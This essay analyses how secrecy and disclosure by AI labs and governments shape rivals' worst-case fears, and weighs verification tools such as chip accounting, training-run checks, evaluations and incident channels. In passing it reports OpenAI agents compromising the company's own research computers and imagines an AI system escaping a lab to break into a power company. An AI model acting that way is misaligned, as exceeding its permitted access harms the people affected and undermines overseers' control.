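In 2025 and 2026, outsiders struggled to judge AI developers' progress, but few developers seem to have created this uncertainty on purpose. Firms mostly withheld information to protect trade secrets or to keep dangerous tools from criminals, and sometimes they could not judge their own progress either. A rival who sees only that information is missing may not be able to tell why, and may mistake ordinary commercial secrecy for strategic ambiguity.

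### Models that only their makers can use

AI companies use new models internally before they sell them, and some models never go on sale. OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that most people still thought of AI as chatbots and better search, although its systems could already do far more. On 8 September 2026 it announced that an internal system had solved a Millennium Prize problem in fluid dynamics, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, according to the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网's *AI会杀死我们吗，为什么最懂的人现在最害怕？* (2026). Competitors could not test what else the system could do, which gave them reason to worry. But OpenAI's need to attract customers, investors and recruits would be enough to explain the announcement.

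Keeping models unreleased also distorts outsiders' estimates of how fast AI is progressing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses an index that combines the scores of Anthropic's Claude models on many tests. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Based on public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Recent internal models make that hard to believe, and including them raised the estimated pace from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to about 1.9 times. A competitor who tracked only public releases would therefore have underestimated Anthropic and been less alarmed until it learned of the internal models.

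### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but limited access to selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) gives the company's reason: the model might power cyberattacks unless software makers could first test it against their own products. The independent developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, found this reason persuasive. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

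Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview but advertised what it could do. It published a 244-page description of the model, its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. A vendor's blog, Build Fast with AI's *Claude Mythos* (2026), reports that news of the model leaked on 26 March. If so, outsiders knew for 12 days that the model existed without having the description, but this was an accident.

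Foreign governments outside Project Glasswing faced the most uncertainty. They knew that American companies had early access to a tool that could break software their own countries relied on, but they could not check who else was using it. A government that planned for the worst could have seen the defensive programme as a head start for attackers. No public source shows that any government reacted this way, or that Anthropic wanted one to.

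### The evidence METR could not publish

Anthropic's redactions in November 2026 come closer to vagueness aimed at competitors. From August to October, the company let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw internal training data and test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace would not have surprised them.

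At 1.3 times the old pace, a year's worth of progress takes about nine months. At 3 times, it takes four months, which is what a competitor planning for its worst case would assume.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose any removals and whether METR's own findings depended on the removed material. Earlier that year, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by a Claude model, and the public version omitted only five passages that METR had seen.

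Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, admitted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. On this account, Anthropic wanted to stop competitors from copying its methods, which did not require leaving them unsure of its speed. If it had wanted them to be unsure, it probably would not have allowed METR to publish the estimate.

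Competitors still learned that a faster way of working existed, but not what it was. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the unpublished case for acceleration is stronger than the published one, and he reports that many people came to expect faster progress as a result. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for instance, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Like the disclosure in the hold-or-race example that narrowed the chance of a secret race to between 0.35 and 0.45, this disclosure removed the reassuring estimates and left the alarming ones, so it gave competitors no reason to slow down.

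Anthropic had been less forthcoming in August. Its public risk report said that AI had sped up its research by less than twofold, according to Brinsa. In the confidential version that METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company suspected the true figure was lower but considered one above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it gave readers a firmer answer than the company had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what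 it had seen from current ones.

Even if Anthropic had published every redacted page, its competitors would still have had only a range of estimates, because some of the doubt came from things nobody knew. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI. In informal polls they said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, six times METR's estimate of how much faster the models were improving. The two figures measure different things, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for a training run. METR's main estimate itself ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on one technical assumption about the difficulty of test questions.

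### What OpenAI chose to disclose

OpenAI volunteered figures on the same subject two months before METR's assessment appeared. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reported that OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 working days of AI agents' effort for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI also said that it had built what it called an automated research intern and aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that agents finished 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23 per cent in March.

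OpenAI said it wanted to inform public debate and encourage other firms to publish similar figures, which it argued the law should require. It kept the right to protect "security and proprietary information". A competitor can use the figures to judge how heavily OpenAI relies on AI but not to copy its methods. The contrast with Anthropic is therefore smaller than it first appears, because both companies let outsiders learn something about their speed but withheld most of what would explain it. However, OpenAI picked its own measures, while METR chose what to conclude from Anthropic's data.

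OpenAI warned that research as a whole would probably speed up less than these figures imply, because work that AI cannot do becomes the bottleneck. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

A disclosure by OpenAI bears directly on assurance. In July the company discovered that its agents had compromised its research computers, and it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which models learn from rewards. In August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of the model's hacking ability. Over the next week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, but increased use by other models offset about 85 per cent of that decline.

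OpenAI presented this as a lesson about how safety controls work. A competitor could conclude from it that a company can halt work on its most powerful model and still keep most of its machines busy with AI research. Being open about a pause can therefore make the next one less reassuring to competitors.

### DeepSeek's costs and chips

The American response to DeepSeek in January 2025 shows how rivals reacted to a competitor that was open about its model but left its resources in doubt. DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, on 20 January. The American chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value on 27 January. Donald Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised R1 on X and said OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

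Altman's post said unusually directly that OpenAI had changed its schedule because of a competitor. It is less clear which releases the company moved. OpenAI released the o3-mini model four days later, but Altman had already promised it within a couple of weeks. He was also reacting to a model that anyone could download and test, so the post is evidence of ordinary competition rather than fear about something hidden.

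It was unclear how much DeepSeek had spent. In the technical report for V3, the model underlying R1, the company put the cost of training at about $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at $2 an hour. It stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments, but many commentators treated it as the whole cost. Alexandr Wang, later a co-author of the MAIM proposal, told CNBC he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which he said the company could not discuss because American export rules banned their sale to China. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, also estimated about 50,000 chips but thought they included many weaker ones that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

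Americans had reason to worry either way. If DeepSeek had few chips, its engineers had become remarkably efficient, and if it had many, export controls had failed to keep them out of China. But the recommendations hardly depended on how many it had. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the cost of a given level of AI had already been falling at roughly this rate, and that efficient Chinese developers made the controls more important. Someone who recommends the same policy for every plausible number of chips does not need the maxmin rule to justify it. They may have found a policy that works in every case, or they may have chosen it beforehand.

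DeepSeek gave US AI companies a new argument for spending plans they had already made. OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, six days before Nvidia's shares fell. Meta had announced a 2025 budget of $60 billion to $65 billion three days before the fall, and kept to it afterwards. Investors who sold Nvidia shares drew the opposite conclusion, that cheap training might reduce demand for chips.

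DeepSeek may have had ordinary reasons to say little. If it had any banned chips, admitting this would have exposed its suppliers, and it had no easy way to prove that it had none. No public evidence shows that it kept quiet to influence American policy.

### Calling for a slowdown while racing

By September 2026 the leaders of the largest American developers were saying publicly that AI was advancing too fast. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. On 12 September Amodei wrote that developers must slow down how fast they improve their models. The Chinese magazine writer 笛苇 (2026) recounts in *“拔掉插头也没用”，AI吓跑工程师* that Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, soon backed Amodei's call. Altman added that he could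 pause training if necessary.

By the end of the month, Anthropic had published the safety documentation for another model, Claude Opus 5.5. The company had probably finished most of the work before Amodei wrote, so the timing doesn't show bad faith. But a competitor looking for signs of restraint would have seen a new model. A public call for everyone to slow down also leaves unclear what whoever makes it will do if the others refuse.

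Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic that month, gave the most direct account of why the company kept going. He said his colleagues understood the danger but felt locked into a race they had to win, because other laboratories might not act responsibly. This is one person's impression after four months at the company. The reasoning also doesn't require any aversion to ambiguity, although it sounds like planning for the worst. Someone who was 80 per cent sure that a competitor would be careless would race on expected value alone. More openness about capabilities would not help much, since the fear is about how a competitor would behave once it had very powerful AI.

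Profit explains much of the same behaviour. Todd (2026) finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing 8 times a year in 2026. According to 虎嗅网's *“AI毁灭人类”警报拉响，OpenAI、Anthropic前研究员离职发声* (2026), the five largest technology companies had invested more than $1 trillion in AI infrastructure over 2025 and 2026, and any developer that slowed down alone would lose ground. A company in that position would hurry even if it knew every competitor's exact capabilities. OpenAI's two-week pause in July followed a safety failure in its own systems and had nothing to do with news about a rival.

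The commentary on 虎嗅网 adds that warnings can speed up AI development. When a developer describes how dangerous its systems are, investors and governments take this as evidence that they are powerful, and some of the same companies sell protection against the threats that AI creates. The argument is hard to test, but it fits the Mythos announcement, which served as both a warning and effective advertising. If it is right, a developer can push rivals to go faster even by describing its capabilities plainly.

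### The Pentagon's declared race

The American military stated its intentions clearly. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (a post formerly called secretary of defense), sent senior officials an AI strategy for the department (Department of War, 2026). He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and told them to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. A board that met monthly would have the power to waive rules that Congress had not written into law. The department's public announcement, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, set the goal of becoming the world's "undisputed AI-enabled fighting force".

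The capabilities are less clear. Hegseth's memo refers to special projects in classified annexes and orders officials to accelerate those too. Foreign governments therefore know that secret military AI projects exist and are speeding up, but not what they are. This is the closest the public record comes to showing a state deliberately using hidden capability, but the evidence is weak. Armed forces routinely classify weapons projects, and the officials who received the memo needed to know that its deadlines covered secret work.

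Foreign analysts can also reduce their uncertainty by testing commercial models. Hegseth wants the military to have the newest ones within 30 days of their public release, so analysts can learn a good deal about what American forces will soon be using. It is harder to find out how commanders would use them. The seven lead projects include AI agents that help plan campaigns and carry out strikes, and a system meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

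Another of the seven, Project Grant, is meant to move deterrence from "static postures and speculation" to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". The wording is obscure, but if anything it suggests that the department would rather apply pressure and measure the response than leave an adversary to speculate. The memo also doesn't name any act by a rival that would bring retaliation, so it contains no vague threat.

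Hegseth also doesn't argue from the worst case. He writes that the United States already leads its adversaries in adopting military AI, gives no estimate of what they might be hiding and doesn't mention China. There are simpler explanations for the memo. Trump had already made AI dominance national policy by executive order, and Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) counts the memo as the department's third AI-acceleration strategy in four years. Hegseth also used it for domestic political purposes, attacking diversity programmes and what he called ideological "tuning" of AI models.

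Whatever the motive, a Chinese planner who reads the memo has to put the chance that the United States is racing close to 1. In the hold-or-race example, holding is then worth −20 and racing −5. The plain statement gives China a stronger reason to race than silence would have, whether its planners are optimists or pessimists.

### What Washington and Beijing leave unsaid

By November, Trump sounded different from his Pentagon. The day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he told reporters that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and said of superintelligence that "it may be too super". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. *Trump on superintelligence*, by the blogger jacquesthibs (2026), describes China's official record of the meeting as short and adding little.

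Nobody outside the two governments can tell from this what either has promised to do. The vagueness may be deliberate, since it lets both leaders claim success without accepting a limit, or officials may not have worked out the details. Nothing published so far shows which. The uncertainty is greater for a planner in Beijing because Hegseth's January orders suggested the opposite.

Four days before Trump spoke, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the essay did not call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy.

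An American official could read the essay as a sign that Chinese leaders want mutual restraint, or that they want to reach advanced AI first and more safely. It might also be an article for party members that commits nobody to anything. Like the big power's message in Baliga and Sjöström's model, it required no sacrifice from the sender and was not binding. A pessimist therefore has no reason to drop the worst estimate, though the essay may shift an optimist's best one.

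Chinese developers also say less than American ones about where AI is going. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China*, looked for Chinese counterparts to the long essays on risk by the heads of American laboratories and concluded there were none. But Chinese developers don't necessarily hide their plans. jacquesthibs notes that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

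His impression is that Chinese companies now take seriously the prospect of AI that matches people, but not yet of AI that far surpasses them. If he is right, they publish no plans for superintelligence because they have none. Americans who took this silence as a sign of a secret crash programme would repeat the mistake behind the missile gap. He adds that opinion in China could change quickly. If a company changed its mind and said nothing, outsiders would not be able to tell.

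## How transparency and verification could narrow what rivals fear

An outsider who suspects that a silent competitor has changed its plans needs some way to check. Governments have faced this problem with weapons, and since 1945 they have negotiated dozens of agreements that limit arms or make them easier to see.

In *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control*, Nelson (2013) compared 43 negotiations held between 1945 and 2010 to learn which agreements last. She separates risk from uncertainty, by which she means missing information, much as decision theorists separate risk from ambiguity. Students and interns coded whether negotiators were unsure which weapons the other side held, how well those weapons would perform, or whether the other side was sincere. They also sorted the terms states pursued into two groups.

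Terms in the first group, risk reduction, limit what a state could lose. Ceilings and bans limit the damage of a war, and a short agreement with an easy exit limits the harm if the other side cheats. Terms in the second group, uncertainty management, give a state more information or more room to adapt, such as through data exchanges, notifications and procedures for amending the treaty. Inspections do both. Nelson also counts vague wording as uncertainty management, because states can reinterpret it as circumstances change. A treaty can therefore be vague about what it requires and still make weapons easier to observe.

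Nelson finds that agreements last longer when they cover many matters and include confidence-building measures, such as inspections and data exchanges, that address several sources of uncertainty at once. Narrower agreements are quicker to reach but don't last as long. She contrasts SALT I, the limited American-Soviet missile agreement of 1972, with the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which opened tanks, aircraft and other heavy weapons to intrusive inspection and outlived the Soviet Union. But Russia suspended its participation in the European treaty in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

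The evidence is suggestive at best. Nobody coded the cases a second time, which Nelson says would have been ideal. She also left out negotiations that did not involve the United States. States that already trust each other may also be more willing to accept intrusive terms, in which case trust could explain why their agreements last.

She argues that negotiators often choose their goals by starting from the worst case they can picture, which bears more directly on the maxmin rule. Ronald Reagan wrote that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, left him "greatly depressed". When he met Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik three years later, they exchanged proposals to abolish whole categories of nuclear weapons before the talks collapsed over American missile defence. Nelson thinks starting from the worst case leads states to concentrate on one frightening weapon and neglect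 other sources of doubt. A treaty that banned only the largest AI training runs might have the same weakness, because a rival would still wonder about better algorithms and smaller data centres.

Limits on development also seem harder to negotiate than limits on the number of weapons. Eight of 11 negotiations on limiting nuclear weapons ended in agreement, compared with four of seven on limiting nuclear tests, though these samples are too small to prove much. Nelson suggests that a test ban keeps states from acquiring new technology, while a cap may leave their ability to strike unchanged. Most proposed limits on AI would restrict development, as a test ban does.

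### Why governments turn inspectors away

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain that monitoring has to reveal enough to convince a rival that a state is complying, but what it reveals may also help the rival to attack. States would presumably sign more agreements with inspections if openness carried less risk.

Monitoring that reassures a rival can also make the inspected state less safe. On a scale from 0, where inspectors see nothing, to 10, where they see everything, a rival might not trust an agreement monitored at less than 6, while the inspected state might become unsafe above 4. The two then cannot agree, even though both would rather save the money they spend on arms. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq after 1991, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Saddam's belief that inspectors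 were locating him for American bombers is an extreme example. Satellites settled the dispute over the missile gap only because the Soviet Union could not keep them out, and Washington could use the same photographs to count Soviet missiles and to target them.

Inspections are probably more intrusive for AI than for missiles, and more dangerous to the host. To find out what a data centre is for, a rival has to learn something about the software running there, which requires a closer look than counting missiles does. An inspector could also copy a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, onto a few portable drives, which makes them easier to steal than a missile.

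Governments can make verification less risky for the state being inspected in two ways. They can have engineers design checks that give a rival the information it needs while revealing little else, or they can make themselves less vulnerable to what inspectors learn, for instance by hardening their data centres.

### How reliable an inspection has to be

An imperfect inspection can change a pessimist's mind. The rival in the hold-or-race example holds back once its highest estimate of the probability of a secret race falls below 2/7. Suppose that estimate starts at 0.45, and inspectors who never raise false alarms search and find nothing. The estimate then falls below 2/7 if the inspectors would have caught a secret race at least 52 per cent of the time. If the estimate starts at 0.8, a clean search is enough only if they would have caught one more than 90 per cent of the time.

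These figures apply only if the rival knows how good the inspectors are. Suppose it thinks only that they would catch a secret race between 30 and 90 per cent of the time. A rival that started at 0.45 and used the midpoint of 60 per cent would lower its estimate to about 0.25 and hold. A maxmin rival would assume 30 per cent, lower its estimate only to 0.36, and race. Reassuring the maxmin rival would require proving a higher minimum detection rate, because it ignores the average.

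Governments could establish that minimum by running practice inspections. If one side hid a mock training project among real ones and the other side's inspectors looked for it, both would learn how often the inspectors succeed. A few dozen such trials would reassure a pessimist more than a cleverer but untested method.

### Counting data centres and chips

Computing power is the easiest part of a rival's AI programme to observe. Satellites can photograph large data centres and their cooling equipment, and analysts can estimate how much electricity a site draws. Whatever the owner claims, that electricity limits how many chips the site can run, which gives an observer who assumes the worst an upper limit to plan around. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, a site that draws 100 megawatts can run at most about 71,000 chips.

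The limit applies only to sites the analysts have found. A state could spread its chips across many ordinary-looking buildings or rent machines abroad. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An estimate of China's computing power based on photographs of China would have missed the chips in those overseas data centres.

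Accounting for chips could close part of this gap. Suppose a country has bought or made a million advanced chips and inspectors count 950,000 at declared sites. The missing 50,000 may be broken, in storage or in a secret data centre. If the figure of a million is right, the worst case is a secret data centre with 50,000 chips.

For China, the first figure is becoming harder to establish. Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own. If that continues, American sales records will cover a shrinking share of China's computing power. Export controls also make that computing power harder to measure, because they give owners of banned chips a reason to hide them.

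Even a perfect count of a rival's chips would leave its capability in doubt, because algorithms improve. Suppose outsiders don't know whether the rival's methods become two or four times as efficient each year. After two years, the same chips could do the work of either 4 or 16 times as many. Knowing the maximum number of chips is still useful, but the most those chips might be able to do increases every month that inspectors know nothing about the algorithms.

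### Checking training runs and inspecting sites

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what chips have been used for. Each chip would occasionally save a record derived from the model it was training. Developers would keep a log of every large training run, including the data and settings. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and repeat small parts of the logged runs to check that the chips' records matched the logs.

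Inspectors could lower a rival's worst-case estimate of secret training by checking a random sample of chips instead of every machine. If a secret run used 1 per cent of a country's registered chips, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But the sample can include only registered chips, so the method depends on accurate chip accounting. It also needs chips whose records their owners cannot alter. The method is still a research proposal.

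Training records would show a rival's pace better than its capability, because a developer can improve a finished model by giving it better tools, letting it reason for longer, or running thousands of copies together. Even complete records would not establish what the developer meant to do with the model, since large training runs can have peaceful purposes.

Inspectors could answer more of these questions by visiting sites. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have decades of experience, including at sites whose owners have secrets to protect. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host can cover sensitive equipment while inspectors choose at random which areas to see. Inspectors of AI sites might similarly choose a few computers and confirm that they were serving customers rather than training a model. But as in Iraq, inspectors who found nothing at one site would learn little about the others.

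### What outside evaluators can establish

Evaluators can learn about a model's capabilities directly by testing it, whereas chip counts give only indirect evidence. AI companies already use outside evaluators, so testing is the most mature method of looking inside an AI programme. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) proposed sharing evaluations between countries, holding joint exercises to find models' weaknesses, and publishing descriptions of what models can do. Their proposals came from a workshop that OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, hosted for companies, officials and academics.

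Tests can establish a lower limit on a model's abilities more easily than an upper one. A model that breaks into a test network can do at least that, but one that fails might succeed with better instructions, more time or additional training. Shoker and colleagues noted that developers themselves often discover what a model can do only by testing it after training. An evaluation can therefore confirm a rival's fears more easily than it can dispel them, and it covers only the models that the developer hands over. Evaluators can also measure pace, but METR's range for Anthropic was too wide to give a pessimistic competitor much reassurance.

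Incident reports address a different unknown, whether a harmful event was deliberate. They can stop a government from mistaking harm from an escaped AI system for an attack, if they arrive quickly and the government believes them. The table compares the six methods.

| Method | What it narrows | Does it lower the worst case? | Maturity | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observing data centres | Computing power | Yes, for known sites | In use | Hidden sites, rented machines, software |
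| Accounting for chips | Computing power | Yes, if production records are complete | Partial, through sales and export records | Smuggled or unrecorded chips, better algorithms |
| Checking training runs | Pace | Yes, for registered chips | Research proposal | Improvements after training |
| Inspecting sites | Computing power and how it is used | Only if inspectors can go anywhere | Long practice with weapons, little with AI | Copies of models elsewhere |
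| Outside evaluation | Capability and pace | Seldom | In use at AI companies | Withheld models, untested abilities |
| Reporting incidents | Intention, after an accident | Only if the rival believes the report | Beginning | Incidents nobody reports |

The methods that set a ceiling all concern computing power and its use. None of them can show what a government would do with very powerful AI.

### Demonstrating restraint

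A government that can't prove it is weak could try to show that it would not abuse its strength. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. The aim is to protect the United States by reducing the chance that a frightened adversary attacks it before it obtains that power.

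Patell and Guest's first approach is to attach a penalty to breaking a promise. A president could publicly vow to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the vow would damage the country's reputation. But suppose an aggressive American government would gain 100 by dominating China and lose 20 from a ruined reputation. It would make the same vow as a peaceful government and break it later. Only a penalty above 100 would make the vow believable, and Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary reputational damage could be that large. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might have lost the power to retaliate.

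They describe two reasons why present behaviour is a poor guide to future behaviour. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that AI could make a country so powerful that the consequences restraining it today no longer matter. The second is that the country's leaders, or their aims, could change. A Chinese official might believe that the current president is peaceful and still worry about a successor with overwhelming power, or about how such power would change the current president.

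The second approach is to make abuse difficult or impossible, through what Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees. The measures they consider include writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that govern how AI models behave, and using hardware to keep models from having certain capabilities. A foreign government would need to verify that these limits existed and that nobody could remove them, so a guarantee about intentions depends on inspection. Patell and Guest think credible restraint would be hard to achieve if everyone were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage. They call some of the more effective mechanisms speculative because the technology doesn't exist.

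They argue that restraint becomes more feasible when an adversary is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is close to one, and whether it would use that advantage to destroy other states. Whether that uncertainty helps depends on how the adversary reasons. Suppose it puts the chance of each condition, given the ones before it, between 0.2 and 0.8, and would attack if it put the chance of all three above 0.2. A government that used the middle estimate of 0.5 for each would put the chance of all three at 0.125 and wait. A maxmin government would use the highest estimates, put the chance at about 0.51, and attack.

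But the United States would not have to eliminate every fear. If it lowered the highest estimate of its willingness from 0.8 to 0.3, the product would fall to 0.19, and even the maxmin government would wait. This supports Patell and Guest's view that incomplete reassurance can be enough, though they do not consider the maxmin rule. It would also help if the rival believed the American lead was temporary, because the promise would then have to last only until others caught up.

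Washington's recent statements have done little to lower that estimate. In a November interview, Bessent praised an agreement with China on human control of military AI, but he also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The agreement concerns intention, which a rival has no obvious way to check. Satellites can't show whether a person approved an attack or had time to consider it.

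### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the Washington summit later that month, their leaders agreed to continue the dialogue and to create a channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, though the one-page Chinese statement gave few details.

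*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising the next exchange "by November 2026" and China's State Council as promising it "in November 2026". It is unclear whether that exchange took place. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November, but accounts of the summit do not describe a separate session of the dialogue. Five days later, a caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin opinion article about what the dialogue should cover next, still described the exchange as set for November.

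That is weak evidence that it had not happened, since a caption writer may have repeated the September announcement. The two governments may also count the leaders' own conversation as the exchange. There is clearer evidence that trade officials met. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the countries' new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and that China's commerce ministry announced the meeting.

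The incident channel was also unfinished. On 10 November, Bessent said the two countries were still establishing it, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in September, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

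Chinese commentary recognised the same gap. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, argued that the two sides first had to agree on what counts as a serious risk. They then had to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what would follow if one side failed to report. It warned that the channel must not remain a verbal promise.

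A rival is more likely to believe an explanation that comes early. Suppose an AI system escapes from an American laboratory and breaks into a Chinese power company. If Washington explains the escape only after Beijing has found the intruder, a pessimist in Beijing learns nothing, because a government that had planned the attack would say the same thing. A call before Beijing has noticed is more convincing, because an attacker would be unlikely to warn the target in time to stop the attack. A rule requiring notice within hours, with technical details that help the victim remove the intruder, would therefore reassure a rival more than a telephone line alone.

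The channel would help only after something had gone wrong. Bessent also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri likewise proposed that they discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Such talks could make each country's rules easier for the other to understand. But pre-release tests might never cover models that a developer uses only internally, which are the models outsiders know least about.

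Trump may not want to go much further. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In September Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. An official in Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington will share information about accidents but reject limits it thinks might slow the US down.

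### Disclosure laws and auditors

American law requires more openness from AI companies than the dialogue does from either government. The table draws on the Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) and Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

| Measure | When it applies | What large developers must do |
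|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Undergo independent audits every year from 2028 |
| White House accord | By 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor |

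Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to the last of these. The accord is voluntary, and its minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the companies have to hire their auditors.

Legislators wrote these measures to protect the public from accidents and misuse, not to reassure foreign governments. In a safety framework, a company explains how it decides whether a model is too dangerous to release. The company need not disclose how fast its research is going or what the armed forces plan to do with the results. SB 53 also lets companies redact trade secrets and matters of national security, the information a foreign planner would most like to have.

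SB 53 does require large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. But the law exempts these summaries and the incident reports from public-records requests. A report may therefore make American officials less worried about an American company, but officials in Beijing know only that it exists.

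A foreign rival that fears a bid for military dominance would also not expect the RAISE Act's fines for lying to prevent one. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, and the act's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any of them.

The auditors will have a similar problem, because the companies choose them and a foreign government can neither question them nor see their evidence. Patell and Guest cite a study finding that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's achievements as part of American state power. A planner with that outlook may see little difference between an American company, its American auditor and the American government.

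Rivals can still learn from these arrangements, because some audit results are more believable than others. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own safety failures, so even a rival can believe an audit that reports one. An audit that finds nothing wrong is less convincing, because a dishonest company would want to show the same result.

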